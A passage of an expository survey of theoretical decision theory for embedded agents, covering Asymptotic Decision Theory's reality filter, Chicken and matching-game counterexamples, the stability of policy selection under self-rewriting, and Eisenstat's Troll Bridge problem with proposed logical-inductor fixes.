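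The agent does not know which embedder describes its situation, so it tests them. Let δ_n be a tolerance that shrinks to zero. On day n, the agent keeps an embedder F only if

| E_n( F(the agent itself) ) − E_n( U_n ) | < δ_n,

that is, if F gives roughly the right payoff when the agent's own program goes in. For each embedder that passes this *reality filter*, the agent estimates what it would get from the best strategy for that embedder. It then picks the embedder that promises most and plays the strategy. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains why this leads to taking one box even though the agent can see the predictor's forecast: the agent compares strategies as though each had been in use all along. The method also needs no exploration. But it does not pay in counterfactual mugging, and a repair that chose the strategy with little computation and ran it with more would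 bring back the choice of an early day.

In *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, Demski objected that two such agents would crash into each other in Chicken. One of the embedders describes an opponent who observes the agent's strategy and adapts to it, so it predicts that the opponent will swerve if the agent drives straight. This embedder passes the reality filter because it describes the true situation when the agent's own program is inserted, and the agent chooses it because it predicts the best outcome. The opponent reasons the same way, so neither swerves. Demski proposed testing each embedder with the policy that the agent finally selects.

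*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* replies that the agents can't keep crashing. If they did, the optimistic embedder would keep predicting a win, the estimates would show the discrepancy, and the embedder would fail the filter. The remaining embedders recommend swerving.

The same write-up also describes a worse fault. An original theorem stated that the agent would do at least as well as every strategy on its list, which is false. Suppose the agent gets 1 if its move matches its opponent's, and the opponent chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" each yield 1. The version of the method in the theorem gives equal weight to strategies of equal value, so it mixes the two, and the players match only half the time. In the write-up, a replacement theorem, restricted to embedders for which the agent would never prefer to have been optimising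 for a different one, was still a conjecture and was suspected to be false.

The restriction to finite lists also matters. An infinite list could contain, for each number k, an embedder in which pressing a button gives an electric shock the first k times and a reward every time after that. After every shock, the next press still gives a reward under some embedder, so the agent presses forever. An agent that every day keeps its wine for one more day makes much the same mistake.

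### Would the agent keep its rule?

Settling a policy early raises the question of whether the agent would later want to replace the procedure. Backward induction, the strongest of the stopping rules above, has a counterpart in philosophy called sophisticated choice, in which an agent plans around what it expects to do later. In counterfactual mugging, such an agent foresees that it will refuse to pay. A commenter on Soto's essay pointed out that the agent would, if it could, rewrite itself beforehand as one that pays.

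Demski thinks policy selection is probably more stable. If a policy would gain by replacing itself with another program that runs about as fast, it can instead look up what the inductor predicts that program would do, and do the same. He was still not satisfied, because the agent locks in its first choice of policy. He would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without choosing to rewrite itself.

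The later tiling results of Demski and colleagues cover several versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses by its initial beliefs how to respond to whatever it later observes. They rest on strong assumptions about what the agent knows. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note that builds on them, replaces logical omniscience with an agent that learns. Let g_t be the amount by which rewriting itself looks better than the best ordinary action in round t, or zero if it looks no better. Under the note's conditions,

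(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T) / T → 0 as T grows.

The result requires, among other conditions, that the agent's estimates come to track the rewards it gets and, in the main version, that its action after one observation is statistically independent of its action after another. Even if the average gap goes to zero, the gap can still be large on rare occasions. If g_t were 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 otherwise, the average over a million rounds would be 0.00002, yet the agent would have had a strong reason to rewrite itself in 20 of those rounds. The result also compares policies by the prices of a single round, so it does not determine how long an agent should think before fixing a policy.

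### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats policy selection whichever early day is chosen, and *Troll Bridge* describes it in full. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic or random exploration. In the version for policy selection, the agent gets 0.5 for not crossing, 1 for crossing, and 0 for crossing while the exploration clause is active.

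An agent that starts out expecting the bridge to explode will cross only when it explores, and the bridge will explode each time, seeming to confirm the agent's expectation. This is a familiar case of unlucky initial beliefs, but an agent that starts out with good beliefs also stops crossing if it thinks for long enough. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses on problem n, it gets 0", and let n be large.

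1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of C by day e(n), and that the agent crosses.
2. Given the proof, the early prices put the value of crossing near 0. Staying off the bridge is worth 0.5, so the best policy does not cross.
3. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

So if C has a proof by day e(n), C is true. The agent's theory can prove this for all sufficiently large n, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove C itself. Once the inductor finds that proof, the agent crosses only when it explores.

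A slower-growing e(n) only postpones this. If the proof appeared on day 1,000, an agent with e(n) = √n would stop crossing at about problem 1,000,000, and one with the base-2 logarithm at about problem 10^301. If e(n) never passed some fixed day, the agent might avoid this, but it would then choose its policies by that day's prices forever. LIDT with exploration has the same problem. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting the full payoff on every ordinary round, and then find the proof and stop.

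An outside observer can see that the agent would do better to keep crossing. The agent can't learn this from its own records, because once it crosses only when exploring, every crossing ends in an explosion and C is true. The agent is not avoiding the bridge out of caution about a small risk. In a related version, where the agent assigns probability zero to whatever logic refutes, it stays off the bridge even if the explosion would lose it only a millionth of a unit and a safe crossing would gain it ten. It is certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it does not weigh the odds that its logic is sound. A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning keeps crossing if it starts with a high enough estimate of the bridge's value.

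One commenter thought it was sane for the agent to reason that it can cross only if something has gone wrong with its logic, and so should not cross. Demski replied that an agent should work out an action's consequences without first assuming that only an insane agent would take it. A chess player who broke this rule might reject a good move as insane only because he usually avoided it.

The argument requires the agent to believe C as soon as a proof of C appears, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that it always would. He suggested considering a trader that holds 90 percent of the initial wealth and trades to get the agent to cross. *Passing Troll Bridge* follows this up by examining the details of the algorithm. If the inductor immediately gives probability 1 to every proven sentence, the agent probably stops crossing. It may also stop with the published algorithm, which limits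 traders' budgets by scaling down each order according to what the trader could lose in any plausible world. A trader can't lose anything by buying a proven sentence, so once a proof of C arrives, a trader with very little money can buy any number of shares of C that it can write down, and overwhelm the wealthy trader.

The same loophole affects the wealthy trader in the 5-and-10 problem, who keeps the agent from taking the 10 by holding down its value. If a proof arrived that taking the 10 yields 10, a small trader could overwhelm the wealthy one and the agent would take the 10. *Passing Troll Bridge* suggests that the order in which proofs arrive could lead any inductor to take either bill.

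To close the loophole, *Passing Troll Bridge* limits the number of shares a trader can move in a day according to its remaining budget. A rich enough trader can then keep the value of crossing just above 0.5, say 0.505, even if a proof of C appeared. Since a proof would no longer make the agent believe C, the step that Löb's theorem requires fails and no proof appears. The rich trader also tends to make money, because its bets on a safe crossing pay off whenever the agent is not exploring. The argument still lacks a proof that the trader is very unlikely to go broke first, and it assumes that news of safe crossings arrives at least as fast as news of explosions.

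The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, since a trader with fast-growing bets on settled sentences could exploit it, but the theorems proved for logical inductors still hold for it. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions another way to get the agent to cross, which is to value actions by some account of what would happen if the agent took them, rather than by conditional expectations. Such an agent can believe everything it proves and still cross.
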